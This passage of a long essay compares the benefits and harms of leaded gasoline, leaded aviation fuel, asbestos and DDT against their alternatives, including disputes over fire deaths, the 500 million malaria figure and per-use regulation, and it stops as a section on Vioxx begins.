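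The health figure is deliberately low. Schwartz and colleagues counted about $3,500 in treatment and extra teaching for each of the 172,000 children whom the rule would keep below 25 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood. They assigned no value to preventing lasting damage, or to benefits for children who would have been below that level anyway, so they left out much of the IQ loss that McFarland and colleagues later estimated. The blood-pressure benefit is less certain, and EPA did not rely on it because other scientists had not had time to review the studies. It comes mostly from avoided deaths, valued at $1 million each.

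These figures show how far a product's advantage can shrink once its competitors have developed. They cannot show what TEL was worth in 1925, when refiners had neither the equipment nor decades of experience with unleaded fuel. Comparisons elsewhere had similar results. Kovarik reports that in 1996 the World Bank estimated the health savings from phasing out leaded gasoline at more than ten times the cost of switching.

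EPA still allowed 0.10 grams of lead per gallon of gasoline to protect some older cars, trucks and farm machines. Their engines had soft valve seats, the surfaces against which the valves close, and lead kept these from wearing. GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986), a report to Congress by its audit office, gives EPA's estimate that these engines needed between 0.04 and 0.07 grams per gallon. The risk of wear without lead may have been small, since the Army had switched many kinds of vehicle to unleaded fuel in the 1970s without a detectable increase in valve trouble. EPA was considering a total ban and asked for more evidence on how much lead such engines needed. Meanwhile, it lowered the limit for everyone from about ten times that level to roughly what these engines might need.

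### The reasonable alternative design test

Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, American courts make a similar comparison between a product and a reasonable alternative design. If a guard would add $20 to the cost of a power saw and prevent $50 of expected injuries, the unguarded saw has an incremental net benefit of −$30. Its maker cannot defend the design by citing the saw's usefulness for cutting wood, because the guarded saw is just as useful.

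The test works less well for a product like TEL. A court would have to decide whether gasoline blended with benzol is a safer design of leaded gasoline or a different product. If it is a different product, it may not count as an alternative design that the maker should have used. The injured person must also prove what the maker could have done, but the best evidence is in the maker's files. Midgley's papers on alcohol and benzol became public 70 years after he wrote many of them. And a lawsuit needs someone who can trace an injury to a product, which a child who lost a few IQ points to traffic fumes could hardly do.

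A product with no reasonable alternative will usually pass the test even if it does more harm than good, because the exception for extremely dangerous and nearly useless products is narrow. The incremental formula is stricter because it always counts going without the product as an alternative.

### Alternatives that need investment, or carry their own hazards

Some alternatives exist only if somebody pays to develop them. In the summer of 1920 Boyd went to Yale to study with Harold Hibbert, a chemist trying to turn plant waste into alcohol. The cheapest process gave 20 gallons from a ton of wood, and Boyd thought a commercial plant would need at least 50. A stronger acid gave enough alcohol but cost more. Boyd wrote that the prospects justified "a large amount of further research."

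Once TEL was selling, its makers had little reason to pay for research that might replace it. C.-E. A. Winslow of Yale, a member of the Surgeon General's committee, recommended an intensive search for less poisonous antiknock agents, but the committee left that out of its 1926 report. A company that hasn't looked for a substitute can truthfully say it knows of none, so a fair comparison has to include substitutes that a reasonable research effort would probably have produced. The same difficulty affects comparisons involving asbestos and proposals for slower or narrower AI development.

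Such research can be worth paying for even when it will probably fail. By EPA's 1986 figures, cutting lead was worth about $1.3 billion a year, excluding the benefits of lower blood pressure. A one-in-ten chance of making the switch a year earlier would have justified spending up to $130 million.

A promising substitute can still have problems of its own. In November 1924, a few weeks after the Bayway deaths, the German chemical company IG Farben let Kettering test an additive that he correctly guessed was iron carbonyl. He calculated that replacing a pound of TEL would cost 70 cents, against at least $1.16 for the TEL, and he described the additive as "non-poisonous." But it left deposits on the spark plugs, and he suspected that it wore out cylinders. Farben denied the wear, and the additive went on sale in Germany in 1926. An Ethyl researcher later said that a tremendous effort had failed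 to solve the problem. Ethyl had an interest in that conclusion, but it could not have ignored the deposits, since it had needed a bromine compound to deal with lead deposits.

Alternatives also cause harm, which is Hₐ in the formula. Schwartz and colleagues note that researchers have linked benzene to leukemia, so a fuel containing 40 percent benzene might have replaced one poison with another. Leaded gasoline also contained ethylene dibromide, a suspected carcinogen that refiners added to control lead deposits. Kovarik considers alcohol safer than either lead or benzene blends, but it was also the substitute that Prohibition constrained most.

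### Leaded aviation fuel

Many small aircraft with piston engines still burn 100LL, a leaded gasoline. In 2024 Congress required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to plan a move to unleaded fuel. AVweb's *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here* describes the final plan, which the agency published on 30 July 2026. The FAA aims to end the use of leaded aviation gasoline by the end of 2030, with two more years for Alaska, where many remote places have only one storage tank and fuel arrives in seasonal deliveries.

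The argument that no replacement is ready is stronger for planes than it was for cars in 1925, because a fuel that damages an engine or its seals can bring down a plane. The FAA is comparing three high-octane unleaded fuels for knock, engine operation and damage to materials, and expects to finish in spring 2027. None of the developers supports mixing its fuel with a competitor's, which is a problem for a pilot who fills up at one airport and lands at another that sells a different one. Producers would also have to replace about 180 million gallons of 100LL a year.

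Some aircraft, however, already have an approved substitute. *FAA Expands Approval List For Swift Fuels' 100R Unleaded Avgas* (Walsh, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the FAA added more than 1,200 engine models and 1,600 airframes to the approval for Swift Fuels' 100R, one of the three fuels. Owners still need a placard, a logbook entry and sometimes changes to the engine, and they have to find an airport that sells 100R. For owners who can do this, the only remaining benefit of 100LL is any money and trouble it saves.

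The FAA (2026) also requires airports to keep selling 100LL until safe replacements are widely available. This protects the aircraft that need leaded fuel but also keeps it on sale for those that do not. Ryan (2026), in *Final Unleaded Plan Answers Some Questions, But Puts Off Others*, notes that many decisions await testing and a second plan, which the agency expects to publish in late 2027.

The FAA expects the market to choose the replacement for leaded aviation fuel. Katie Pribyl, acting co-president of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, called that "probably not realistic" and wants the agency to help the industry decide. Fuel companies have reason to hesitate to build plants for a fuel that airports may not choose, so waiting for the market could prolong the use of lead.

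## Asbestos: lives saved from fire against lives lost to disease

The makers of leaded gasoline weighed cheaper fuel against the risk of poisoning. Defenders of asbestos have a more serious case because they can weigh lives saved from fire against lives lost to disease.

### How asbestos protects people and how it kills them

Asbestos is the common name for six minerals that form bundles of fine fibers. The fibers are light and waterproof, and they do not burn. *The asbestos times*, a 2023 essay in Works in Progress, compares their tensile strength with that of steel. Chrysotile, or white asbestos, made up more than 90 percent of what industry used in the twentieth century, according to *Chrysophiles versus Chrysophobes*, Tweedale and McCulloch's 2004 history of the dispute over its safety. The other important commercial types were amosite (brown) and crocidolite (blue).

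Manufacturers could weave asbestos fibers into cloth, mix them with cement or spray them onto a surface. Steel loses strength when hot, so a sprayed coating on a building's girders delays collapse and gives people more time to escape. An asbestos curtain in a theater could hold back a fire on the stage. Asbestos insulation also kept wood and oil away from hot boilers and steam pipes. Schachtman Law's *Unraveling the “Master Historical Narrative” of Asbestos*, a post by a lawyer who defended asbestos cases, retells a witness's story about a navy ship whose insulators had left a stretch of steam pipe bare. A nearby valve broke and sprayed oil onto the pipe, and two sailors died in the fire. The lawyer told the jury that the sailors died because somebody forgot the asbestos, though any heat-resistant insulation would have saved them.

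Asbestos is dangerous when people inhale it. Sprayers, insulators and demolition workers release clouds of fibers, some of them too small to see. The body cannot easily clear the longer ones, which go on damaging tissue for years. In asbestosis, the lungs become so scarred that the patient struggles to breathe. The fibers can also cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Mesothelioma usually appears 30 or 40 years after exposure, sometimes later. Asbestos that nobody disturbs releases few fibers, so people in a building fireproofed with it usually face much less risk than the workers who installed it.

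The danger to workers was known early. A 1918 report to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics said that life insurers generally turned asbestos workers away. In 1930 a British government survey found that a quarter of workers in the industry had asbestosis.

### Rachel Maines's argument

In *Asbestos and Fire* (2005), the historian Rachel Maines argues that asbestos and other fire-prevention technologies worked so well that Americans forgot the danger of fire. Her 2006 History News Network article *Is the Proposed Asbestos Settlement Fair?* gives the main numbers. More than 10,000 Americans died in fires in 1944, compared with about 3,300 in 2000, and fire deaths per person fell by three-quarters. In the mid-1950s, fires killed 3,000 to 4,000 children a year. When she wrote the article, asbestosis and mesothelioma were killing 2,500 to 3,000 adults a year. She thought Americans had traded one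 risk for the other and would probably have made the same trade if they had known everything.

Her argument is stronger if we count years of life as well as deaths. A child who dies at eight may lose 60 years, and a retired insulator dying at 70 perhaps 15. In 1958 a fire at Our Lady of the Angels School in Chicago killed about 90 people, most of them children. An extract from her book in West Virginia Record's *Asbestos worth the risks, author Maines asserts* describes the 1910 building's combustible floors, walls and partitions, and a sudden fire that spread from its wheat-straw ceiling tiles and killed 28 people in one classroom. Parents who read about that fire had good reason to worry more about a school burning down than about a disease that might kill some adults decades later.

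Maines also argues that the country chose asbestos collectively. Hundreds of federal, state and local building codes specified it between 1900 and 1988. Maines's *Engineering Standards as Collaborative Projects* traces one national standard from 1943 to 1991. The standard approved only nine ways of insulating boilers, furnaces and similar equipment. Eight contained asbestos, and builders could not use the ninth on hot pipes, so almost anyone who insulated a hot pipe had to use asbestos. This is good evidence that manufacturers were not solely responsible, but weaker evidence that nothing else would have worked, because a rule that approves only one material leaves competitors little reason to develop another.

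### How many people asbestos kills

The industry made a much less detailed version of this argument in 1973, when Matthew Swetonic, executive secretary of the Asbestos Information Association, a trade body, gave a speech called "Why Asbestos?" to textile manufacturers. In Swetonic (1973), *A Presentation Before the Asbestos Textile Institute*, he complained that the press ignored how asbestos protected lives and property. He estimated the deaths it would cause but not the lives it had saved.

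Swetonic was answering Irving Selikoff, a physician at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York who had organized a conference on asbestos disease in 1964. Selikoff had found that 34 percent of deaths among members of the insulation workers' union came from asbestosis, lung cancer or mesothelioma. According to Swetonic, Selikoff then applied that share to the whole industry, predicting 85,000 deaths among 250,000 workers, or 340,000 among a million. Swetonic said that the figure of a million workers was five times too high and that other workers were not dying at the insulators' rate. His association expected about 25,000 past and present workers to die from asbestos disease, 20,000 of them in the insulation trades.

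He was probably right that insulators were worse off than most. But his forecast looks far too low. At the rate Maines gives, asbestosis and mesothelioma alone would kill 25,000 Americans in eight to ten years, although her figure includes people who never worked in the industry.

Maines's figure leaves out lung cancer. Doctors can seldom tell whether asbestos or smoking caused a patient's lung cancer, so researchers estimate the number from death rates in exposed groups. In 2024 EPA linked asbestos to more than 40,000 American deaths a year, over ten times Maines's figure. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year worldwide to asbestos exposure at work. These totals depend heavily on assumptions about how many people were exposed decades ago and how much dust they breathed, but a count without lung cancer is certainly too low.

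### How much of the fall in fire deaths is due to asbestos

The number of children who died in fires in the 1950s does not show how many more people would have died without asbestos. Codes had specified asbestos for half a century by then, so the country already used a great deal of it, though many older buildings like the Chicago school had little protection of any kind.

Maines's figures allow a rough calculation. If the fire death rate in 2000 was a quarter of the old rate, about 13,200 people would have died in fires that year at the old rate, instead of 3,300. All the improvements in fire safety together prevented about 9,900 deaths. To offset 2,500 to 3,000 deaths from asbestosis and mesothelioma, asbestos would have to account for 25 to 30 percent of the improvement. If the true toll were 10,000 a year, only a quarter of EPA's figure, asbestos would have to account for all of it. Comparing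 a single year is crude, because the people who died of asbestos disease in 2000 had breathed the dust decades earlier, and counting years of life lost instead of deaths would help the defense, but the result still depends heavily on the share of the improvement credited to asbestos.

Nobody has measured how much asbestos contributed to the fall in fire deaths. Babrauskas, a fire-safety engineer, found in his review *Fire Safety* (2020) that the American fire death rate fell from 9.13 per 100,000 people in 1913 to 1.04 in 2018. He says that statistics cannot show how much each cause contributed, so he relies on professional experience. His list of causes includes central heating in place of stoves and kerosene heaters, better housing and building codes, education, better fire departments and medical care, smoke detectors, sprinklers and less smoking, but not asbestos.

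But asbestos contributed to some of the things on his list. Building codes required it, and Maines told the *West Virginia Record* that homes with federally backed mortgages had to have furnaces wrapped in an inch and a half of it. Central heating would have been more dangerous without insulation. Electric light removed many open flames, and manufacturers used asbestos to insulate electrical wiring.

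John Skaggs, a lawyer for insulation workers, attacked Maines's reasoning in a letter to the West Virginia Record, *Author mangles facts in Asbestos and Fire*. He pointed out that smoking was the leading cause of fire deaths and cooking the leading cause of home fires, and that asbestos walls do not help a smoker who falls asleep in bed. He also credited smoke detectors, hydrants and professional firefighters. But smoke detectors are a poor explanation for the three-quarters fall, which Maines dates to between 1900 and 1970, because few homes had them until after that.

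Later evidence shows how well other measures can work. *Fire Safety in the US since 1980*, Messerschmidt's presentation for the National Fire Protection Association, reports 12.0 deaths per 1,000 reported fires between 2014 and 2018 in homes with neither an alarm nor sprinklers, compared with 1.1 in homes with a hardwired alarm and sprinklers. Some of that difference probably reflects newer buildings and richer occupants.

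A defender of asbestos could cite the National Safety Council's *Fire-related Fatalities and Injuries*. Total home fire deaths have fallen since 1980, but deaths per 1,000 home fires rose from 7.1 to 8.9 by 2024, a period in which builders stopped using asbestos. Babrauskas explains the rise differently, saying that plastic furniture burns faster and some newer construction resists fire less well. The newest apartment buildings are also evidence against the asbestos explanation. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Modern Multifamily Buildings Provide the Most Fire Protection* (2025) finds that those built since 2000 are much safer in fires than other housing, and attributes this to sprinklers, self-closing doors and fire-safe materials.

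Works in Progress concludes that it is impossible to say how many lives asbestos saved on balance. A quarter of the total improvement in fire safety would be a lot to credit to one material among so many causes, but nobody can rule it out for the decades before sprinklers and alarms were common.

### Uses that had little to do with fire

The fire argument applies only to asbestos that protected people from fire. Works in Progress reports that as many as 4,000 products once contained asbestos, including toothpaste, and that during the Second World War it replaced scarcer materials in gutters and downspouts. Asbestos cement, used mainly for cheap pipes and wall sheets, accounted for 80 percent of production in 1988. The sheets may slow a fire because they do not burn, but water pipes have no such benefit. By 1988, builders in rich countries had largely stopped spraying asbestos, so that year's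 share does not show how much American asbestos went into fire protection in 1950.

Asbestos probably also prevented some road deaths, because until well into the 1940s it was the only reliable material for brake linings.

The weight of asbestos used in a type of product is a poor guide to the harm it caused. Swetonic expected four-fifths of the industry's deaths to occur in the insulation trades, where workers handled loose, dusty material. Banning asbestos toothpaste and gutters would have saved fewer lives than their share of sales suggests. Defenders of asbestos therefore have to justify its use in insulation and spraying, and it matters whether other materials could have done the same job. Skaggs also says customers bought much of this insulation mainly to keep heat in, and only secondarily to prevent fires.

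### When substitutes became practical

Theaters had an early alternative to asbestos curtains. *On the Safeguarding of Life in Theaters*, an engineering study written when cities were tightening theater rules, found that an asbestos curtain withstood much less heat than people had supposed. A steel curtain insulated on the stage side was far better, but it could be hard to lower and might let suffocating gas into the auditorium.

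The date is less clear for insulation. *The Asbestos Litigation Master Narrative* (2012), a later article by Maines, cites a 1948 trade report on a new Canadian plant where Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, made rock wool, an insulation that doesn't need asbestos. The company was therefore already selling one of the materials that later replaced asbestos, though this doesn't prove that rock wool could have covered every high-pressure steam pipe. According to Works in Progress, asbestos was also replaced by fiberglass in insulation, cellulose fibers in cement, and aramid, a synthetic fiber, in protective clothing.

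The best evidence comes from the World Trade Center, where Tweedale (2008), in *Fire and Risk*, reconstructs the history of the spraying from letters and meeting notes. Contractors began by spraying the North Tower's steel with a coating that probably contained 20 to 30 percent asbestos. Selikoff's team measured 30 to 100 fibers per cubic centimeter of air around sprayers, when the British limit was 2. In April 1970 New York City ordered contractors to control the dust. Inspectors found five sites breaking nearly every rule and shut down three others, and spraying stopped across the city.

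The Port Authority, which owned the towers, sent its construction manager to the coating's manufacturer that same month. The company already had a version made with ceramic fiber. Underwriters' Laboratory, which tests products for safety, judged its fire resistance "at least as good" as the asbestos version's and possibly slightly better. W. R. Grace, another supplier, reformulated its own product within months of an executive hearing Selikoff speak. By 1970, asbestos had almost no remaining advantage over its best alternative in this use. Manufacturers might have replaced it sooner if regulators had pressed them sooner, since the threat of losing sales seems to have been enough to persuade them.

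### The World Trade Center collapse

Workers had sprayed asbestos only as far as the 38th floor of the World Trade Center when builders switched to asbestos-free fireproofing. On 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks, the Fox News commentator Steven Milloy wrote that the towers might have stood longer with asbestos on the upper floors, and he blamed the asbestos researcher Irving Selikoff for the change. In 1981 a Canadian producer, the Asbestos Corporation, had featured the towers in an advertisement with the slogan "When Life Depends On It You Use Asbestos", although most floors had none.

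Arthur Langer, a mineral scientist, and Roger Morse made a more careful case in 2001, arguing that the asbestos coating was denser and held together better than its replacement. The Underwriters' Laboratory result does not fully refute their argument, because a fire test does not show whether a coating will stay on a beam that an airliner has just struck.

Tweedale replies that sprayed asbestos was notorious for falling off. In August 1970 a fire in One New York Plaza, a nearby skyscraper, killed two people, and investigators found that much of the building's sprayed asbestos had come loose. The federal investigation of the towers, published in 2005, concluded that the aircraft impacts had knocked the fireproofing off the steel, exposing it to the heat. Nobody has shown that asbestos would have stayed in place. Even Maines told the *West Virginia Record* that most engineers doubted either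 material could have saved the buildings.

The argument also covers only one extreme event. If asbestos on the upper floors would have provided some extra minutes on 11 September, that gain has to be weighed against the harm to the workers who would have breathed the dust while spraying another 70 floors of each tower, and to those who later had to repair and remove it.

### The historians and the lawsuits

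Much of the published history comes from people paid by one side or the other. Tweedale reports that attorneys defending asbestos companies commissioned most of the work of Peter Bartrip, an English medical historian who called Selikoff a medical fraud. He adds that Bartrip and Maines have both testified at the request of asbestos companies, and that Langer declared industry funding. Skaggs, whose clients were suing, noted that the US Chamber of Commerce helped pay for the newspaper that interviewed Maines.

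The critics have interests as well. Tweedale and McCulloch disclose that McCulloch consulted for the plaintiffs' attorneys in a 2000 case against the British asbestos company Cape. Tweedale declares no competing interest, but the two relied heavily on company files that lawsuits had made public. According to Schachtman Law, David Rosner, whose work on leaded gasoline appears earlier, has said that he is one of only about three historians working for plaintiffs and unions. Rosner (2009), *Trials and Tribulations*, argues that defense lawyers started the practice of hiring historians and says that 57 colleagues had worked for the tobacco industry alone.

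These payments are a reason to check each historian's claims against documents. Some of the most useful evidence passes this check, because anyone can read the standard that required asbestos on hot pipes, which supports Maines, and the 1970 letter rating the asbestos-free coating, which supports Tweedale. The two documents are compatible, since builders could have had good reason to use asbestos in 1943 and little reason to keep using it by 1970.

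Maines disagrees more deeply with Tweedale and McCulloch about responsibility. Maines thinks that because the whole country chose asbestos, the whole country should pay for the sick, preferably through national health insurance. Tweedale and McCulloch emphasize that manufacturers paid for research and publicity defending asbestos after they knew it was dangerous.

### Where the law stands

Denmark banned asbestos for insulation and waterproofing in 1972 and adopted the first total ban in 1980. According to Works in Progress, at least 66 countries had banned it by 2023, including the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia.

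The United States restricted spraying asbestos in 1973 and tried to ban nearly all uses in 1989, but a federal appeals court overturned much of that ban in 1991. Use still collapsed, with imports falling from close to 590,000 metric tons in 1970 to under 15,000 in 2000. One of the last users was the chlorine industry, which uses asbestos diaphragms to separate the two halves of some electrolytic cells. Polymer membranes can do the same job, but converting a plant is expensive.

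In March 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported, and gave some chlorine plants up to 12 years to convert. In June 2025 the agency told a federal court that it would reconsider the rule, but it dropped that plan in July. The rule does not require owners to remove asbestos from existing buildings, where removal can release fibers that would otherwise stay in place.

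Elsewhere, companies still mine and sell asbestos. Baur and Frank (2021), in *Ongoing downplaying of the carcinogenicity of chrysotile asbestos by vested interests*, put annual use at about 1.3 million tons, with Russia and Kazakhstan among the main producers. Producers no longer rely much on fire safety to defend these sales. According to Tweedale and McCulloch, supporters argue that asbestos gives poorer countries useful products such as cement water pipes, which workers can make safely with proper controls. Critics answer that no level of exposure is safe and that controls are often lax where the pipes are sold. In India, where asbestos is known as "the poor man's material", safer tin and fiberglass roofs are available but cost more.

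## DDT: one benefit used to defend many uses

Defenders of the insecticide DDT cite deaths from malaria, much as defenders of asbestos cited deaths from fire even though the mineral also went into gutters and toothpaste. DDT did save a great many people from disease, but only some of its uses had that benefit, and farmers used far more of it than malaria programs did.

### How DDT stops typhus and malaria

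The Swiss chemist Paul Müller discovered in 1939 that DDT kills insects on contact, and he won a Nobel Prize for it in 1948. DDT forces open the channels that let sodium into insects' nerve cells, so the nerves fire uncontrollably and the insects go into spasms and die. During the Second World War, Allied teams dusted soldiers and civilians with DDT powder to kill body lice, which carry typhus. The New Atlantis (2012) describes squads spraying DDT as the armies reached prisoners and slave laborers who were dying of insect-borne disease.

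A mosquito picks up the malaria parasite by biting an infected person, and the parasite then needs a week or more to develop before the mosquito can pass it on. Many malaria-carrying species rest on indoor walls before or after feeding. In indoor residual spraying, workers coat these walls with insecticide so that resting mosquitoes die before the parasites mature. DDT also drives some mosquitoes out of the house, and it stays active on a wall for 6 to 12 months, longer than almost any alternative. Spraying works best when it covers at least 80 percent of the homes in an area, because killing mosquitoes in one home also protects the neighbors.

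Farmers spray DDT outdoors over whole fields, where it can reach soil, water and wildlife. Treating 40 hectares of cotton for one American growing season took as much DDT as treating about 1,700 houses. American use peaked at about 36,000 metric tons in 1959, when the country was already nearly free of malaria, so very little of that DDT can have prevented malaria deaths in the United States.

### The 500 million figure

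The most quoted estimate of DDT's benefit comes from the National Academies' *The Life Sciences* (1970), a survey of biology by the body that advises the American government on science. "It is estimated," the Academy wrote, that DDT had prevented 500 million malaria deaths in little more than two decades. It did not say who had made the estimate or how, and it cited no source. Some later writers dropped "it is estimated" and quoted the number as fact.

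Because there is no method to examine, the Academy's figure of 500 million deaths prevented can only be tested against other figures. Over 22 years, it amounts to about 23 million a year. *Land Use and Wildlife Resources* (1970), published the same year by the Academy's own research arm, the National Research Council, quotes a World Health Organization (WHO) statement crediting DDT with saving about 5 million lives in its first eight years and with cutting malaria deaths in India from 750,000 a year to 1,500. For the Academy's figure to be right, DDT would have to have saved about 30 times as many people every year for 22 years as WHO credited it with saving annually in India.

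WHO's figure for the first eight years averages 625,000 lives saved a year, which would be about 14 million over 22 years. That is probably too low, because the campaign grew. Even if DDT had saved three times as many people each year as it did in India, the 22-year total would be about 49 million. WHO also said that DDT had been the main agent in eradicating malaria from countries with 550 million inhabitants. Someone may have reported a number of people protected as a number of deaths prevented, but this is only a guess.

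WHO's numbers have weaknesses too. The agency was describing its own program, gave no calculation, and credited DDT with gains that were partly due to drugs, drainage and better housing. *The DDT Ban Turns 30*, from the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group opposed to the ban, estimates that DDT saved about 100 million lives and calls that figure conservative. Tens of millions seems plausible, and saving even 5 million lives would justify a good deal of harm.

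In the same paragraph, the Academy also praised DDT for raising farm output and argued that the available substitutes cost more per crop-year and were more dangerous to the people who made and used them. The substitutes' danger to farm workers was a serious argument for spraying crops with DDT, but the malaria deaths were not, because protecting cotton from caterpillars does not prevent malaria. The biochemist Thomas Jukes, in *DDT, Human Health and the Environment*, also cited lives saved from malaria and typhus when he opposed a campaign to end American use, manufacture and export of DDT. His argument was relevant to exports, which health programs abroad might need, but it did little to support spraying American fields.

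Some farm spraying had little to do with feeding people. The National Research Council noted that growers sprayed partly because shoppers rejected wormy apples and regulators limited the insect fragments in food. It thought allowing a few more fragments might be "the lesser of two evils."

### Harm to wildlife and people

DDT dissolves in fat but barely in water, and it breaks down slowly. An animal stores much of the DDT it eats, so the concentration rises at each step of the food chain. The National Academies gave the example of Clear Lake in California, where the water contained 0.02 parts per million of DDD, a closely related breakdown product of DDT. A year later the plankton contained 10 parts per million, the fish that ate plankton 900, and the fish that ate those fish 2,700, or 135,000 times the concentration in the water.

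Birds of prey are at the top of such food chains. Another breakdown product, DDE, reduces the calcium that reaches a forming eggshell, so the shells are thin and crack before the chicks hatch. Laboratory experiments and field studies confirmed the effect, which was a major cause of the decline of ospreys, peregrine falcons, brown pelicans and bald eagles.

The evidence on human health is less settled. WHO said in its 1970 statement that DDT had served at least 2 billion people without one death from DDT poisoning alone, but that record covers only acute poisoning, not diseases that take decades to appear. *The Pine River Statement*, a 2009 review of human studies, found growing evidence that DDT and DDE may be associated with breast cancer, diabetes, poor semen quality, miscarriage and impaired development in children. For breast cancer, several analyses that pooled earlier studies found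 no overall link, but a study of stored blood samples found a fivefold risk among women with high DDT levels who had been young when its use became widespread. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of WHO, classified DDT as "probably carcinogenic to humans," a category based on the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer, not the size of the risk.

Most of the harm to wildlife came from outdoor spraying, but indoor spraying has its own risks. Van den Berg (2009), in *Global Status of DDT and Its Alternatives for Use in Vector Control to Prevent Disease*, cites reports of high exposure among people living where health workers spray houses. A fair account of house spraying has to include that exposure, even if the benefit of preventing malaria outweighs it.

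### What the United States banned in 1972

After environmental groups sued, a federal court ordered EPA in 1971 to begin proceedings to cancel DDT's registration. EPA held seven months of hearings. The presiding official opposed a ban, but the agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, overruled him in 1972 and canceled most uses, including nearly all use on crops.

Ruckelshaus kept an exemption for public health. In 1979 California used DDT against fleas that carried plague. American companies also went on making DDT for foreign buyers and exported more than 300 tons in 1985.

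### How farm spraying weakened malaria control

A few mosquitoes carry mutations that change the sodium channels DDT acts on, or that help them break the chemical down. When farm spray reaches the ditches and pools where mosquitoes breed, it kills most of the others, and the resistant survivors produce the next generation. Their descendants can survive resting on a sprayed wall. House spraying also selects for resistance, but it uses much less DDT and reaches fewer insects.

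Sri Lanka had about a million malaria cases a year before it began spraying houses with DDT, and only 18 in 1963. The government then stopped the program to save money. Malaria returned, with about 600,000 cases in 1968 and early 1969. When health workers resumed spraying, they found that the mosquitoes had become resistant, most likely because farmers had kept using DDT in the meantime. The country switched to malathion, another insecticide, but malaria continued to resurge into the 1980s.

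Farm use was only partly responsible for the reversal. The government's decision to stop spraying let malaria return, and resistance then made the disease harder to control again. Crop spraying therefore reduced the benefit that people cited to defend it, and any estimate of its harm should include the extra malaria.

### The claim that restricting DDT killed millions

The American Council on Science and Health put the death toll since the 1972 DDT ban at 30 to 60 million or more. The Hudson Institute's *The Cost of Banning DDT* cited a documentary filmmaker's figure of perhaps 1.5 million needless deaths a year. It also quoted Steven Milloy, the commentator who had blamed an asbestos researcher after the World Trade Center collapse, calling DDT "a weapon of mass survival." Many of these critics held Rachel Carson responsible because her 1962 book *Silent Spring* had turned public opinion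 against pesticides. The Salon article *Rachel Carson's birthday bashing* (2007) describes how opponents of environmental regulation renewed the accusation around the centenary of her birth.

An American decision could cause deaths in Africa or Asia only by changing what governments there did. The Ayn Rand Institute's *Reject Environmentalism, Not DDT* makes this connection by arguing that countries dependent on US-funded aid agencies cut their use of DDT to satisfy those agencies. The Institute also puts malaria deaths at a million a year. That rate gives 30 million deaths over thirty years, the low end of the American Council on Science and Health's range. A toll that large therefore counts roughly every malaria death in the period as preventable with DDT.

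The economist John Quiggin and the blogger Tim Lambert replied in Prospect that the accusation against Carson was strikingly easy to refute. She had not called for a complete ban, and the American decision of 1972 did not restrict health uses. In 1969, WHO had already given up trying to eradicate malaria worldwide. Its eradication program had never included sub-Saharan Africa, where most malaria deaths now occur.

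The critics have better evidence for a narrower claim, that withdrawing DDT from a malaria program can lead to more deaths. South Africa switched to other insecticides in 1996 and malaria rose sharply. It came back under control after the country returned to DDT, though the country also introduced new drugs. In the mid-1990s Ecuador increased its use of DDT and cut malaria by 61 percent, while cases rose in neighboring countries that were reducing theirs. But Vietnam replaced a poorly funded DDT program in 1991 with bed nets, prompt treatment and newer insecticides, and malaria deaths fell by 97 percent. These cases suggest that the effect of giving up DDT depends on what replaces it.

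WHO took a similar position in 1970. It was looking for substitutes, but warned that immediately discontinuing DDT "would be a disaster to world health." If donors did push some governments to stop using DDT before they had a good replacement, this probably caused deaths, but the evidence does not support a toll of tens of millions.

### The treaty exemption and present use

The same dispute returned when governments negotiated a treaty on long-lasting pollutants. Raloff reported in Science News that few countries objected to eliminating the other chemicals on the list, but that DDT was still the best hope of controlling malaria in many places. The resulting Stockholm Convention, which took effect in 2004, banned the use of DDT in farming but allowed it for disease control. According to the BRS Conventions Secretariat's *Collective Action against DDT*, countries may make or use DDT for public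 health only when they have no safer, effective and affordable alternative, and they must report what they use.

In 2006 WHO endorsed indoor spraying with DDT, including in areas where malaria spreads all year. It requires programs to first confirm that local mosquitoes are still susceptible to it, and it remains committed to phasing DDT out eventually.

Van den Berg, Manuweera and Konradsen (2017), in *Global trends in the production and use of DDT*, found that the world used 3,772 metric tons of DDT for disease control in 2014, down from 5,388 in 2001 and about a tenth of what the United States alone had used in 1959. India was by far the largest user, even though DDT no longer works well in many parts of the country. By 2019 only five countries still sprayed it indoors.

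According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), many countries, particularly in Africa, said they lacked alternatives and could not stop using DDT by 2025. In their most recent decision, the treaty's members agreed that malaria control still justified its use, but "only in a few specific settings," and that they would review the need at their next meeting.

### Judging each use separately

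The incremental net benefit of a product can be positive in one use and negative in another. In an invented example, a country sprays an insecticide on houses and on cotton. Compared with the best alternatives, house spraying brings $200 million a year in extra benefit and $30 million in extra harm, while cotton spraying brings $40 million in extra benefit and $90 million in extra harm. Cotton spraying also breeds resistant mosquitoes, which halve the extra benefit of house spraying to $100 million.

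| What the country allows | House spraying ($ million) | Cotton spraying ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both uses | +70 | −50 | +20 |
| Houses only | +170 | 0 | +170 |
| Cotton only | 0 | −50 | −50 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The manufacturer could truthfully say that the insecticide does more good than harm, because allowing its use both in houses and on cotton is $20 million better than a complete ban. But the country would gain another $150 million by ending cotton spraying, $50 million from the cotton fields and $100 million from better malaria control. The manufacturer's total doesn't show this because it combines the loss in the fields with a larger benefit in houses.

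A defender of cotton spraying could dispute the figures by showing, for example, that the substitutes poison more farm workers, as the Academy argued in 1970. Farm sales might also keep the insecticide cheap for health programs by keeping its factories busy. The country should count both effects, since either could change the cotton figure.

A rule allowing only one use is also hard to enforce. Farmers have reportedly used DDT meant for malaria control on coffee in Ethiopia, and it has turned up in Indian mango growing. If a fifth of the cotton spraying continued illegally and did a fifth of the damage, the "houses only" total would fall from $170 million to $140 million, which is still far better than allowing both uses. But a government that could not keep DDT out of the fields at all would have to choose between a total of $20 million from allowing both uses and zero from allowing neither.

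## Vioxx: fewer stomach bleeds against more heart attacks

The balance of benefit and harm from the painkiller Vioxx depended on the patient, whereas DDT's depended on how it was used. Anyone who took Vioxx received both its benefit and its risk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vioxx in May 1999, and Merck promoted it as a pain reliever that was easier on the stomach than older drugs.

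### How painkillers damage the stomach

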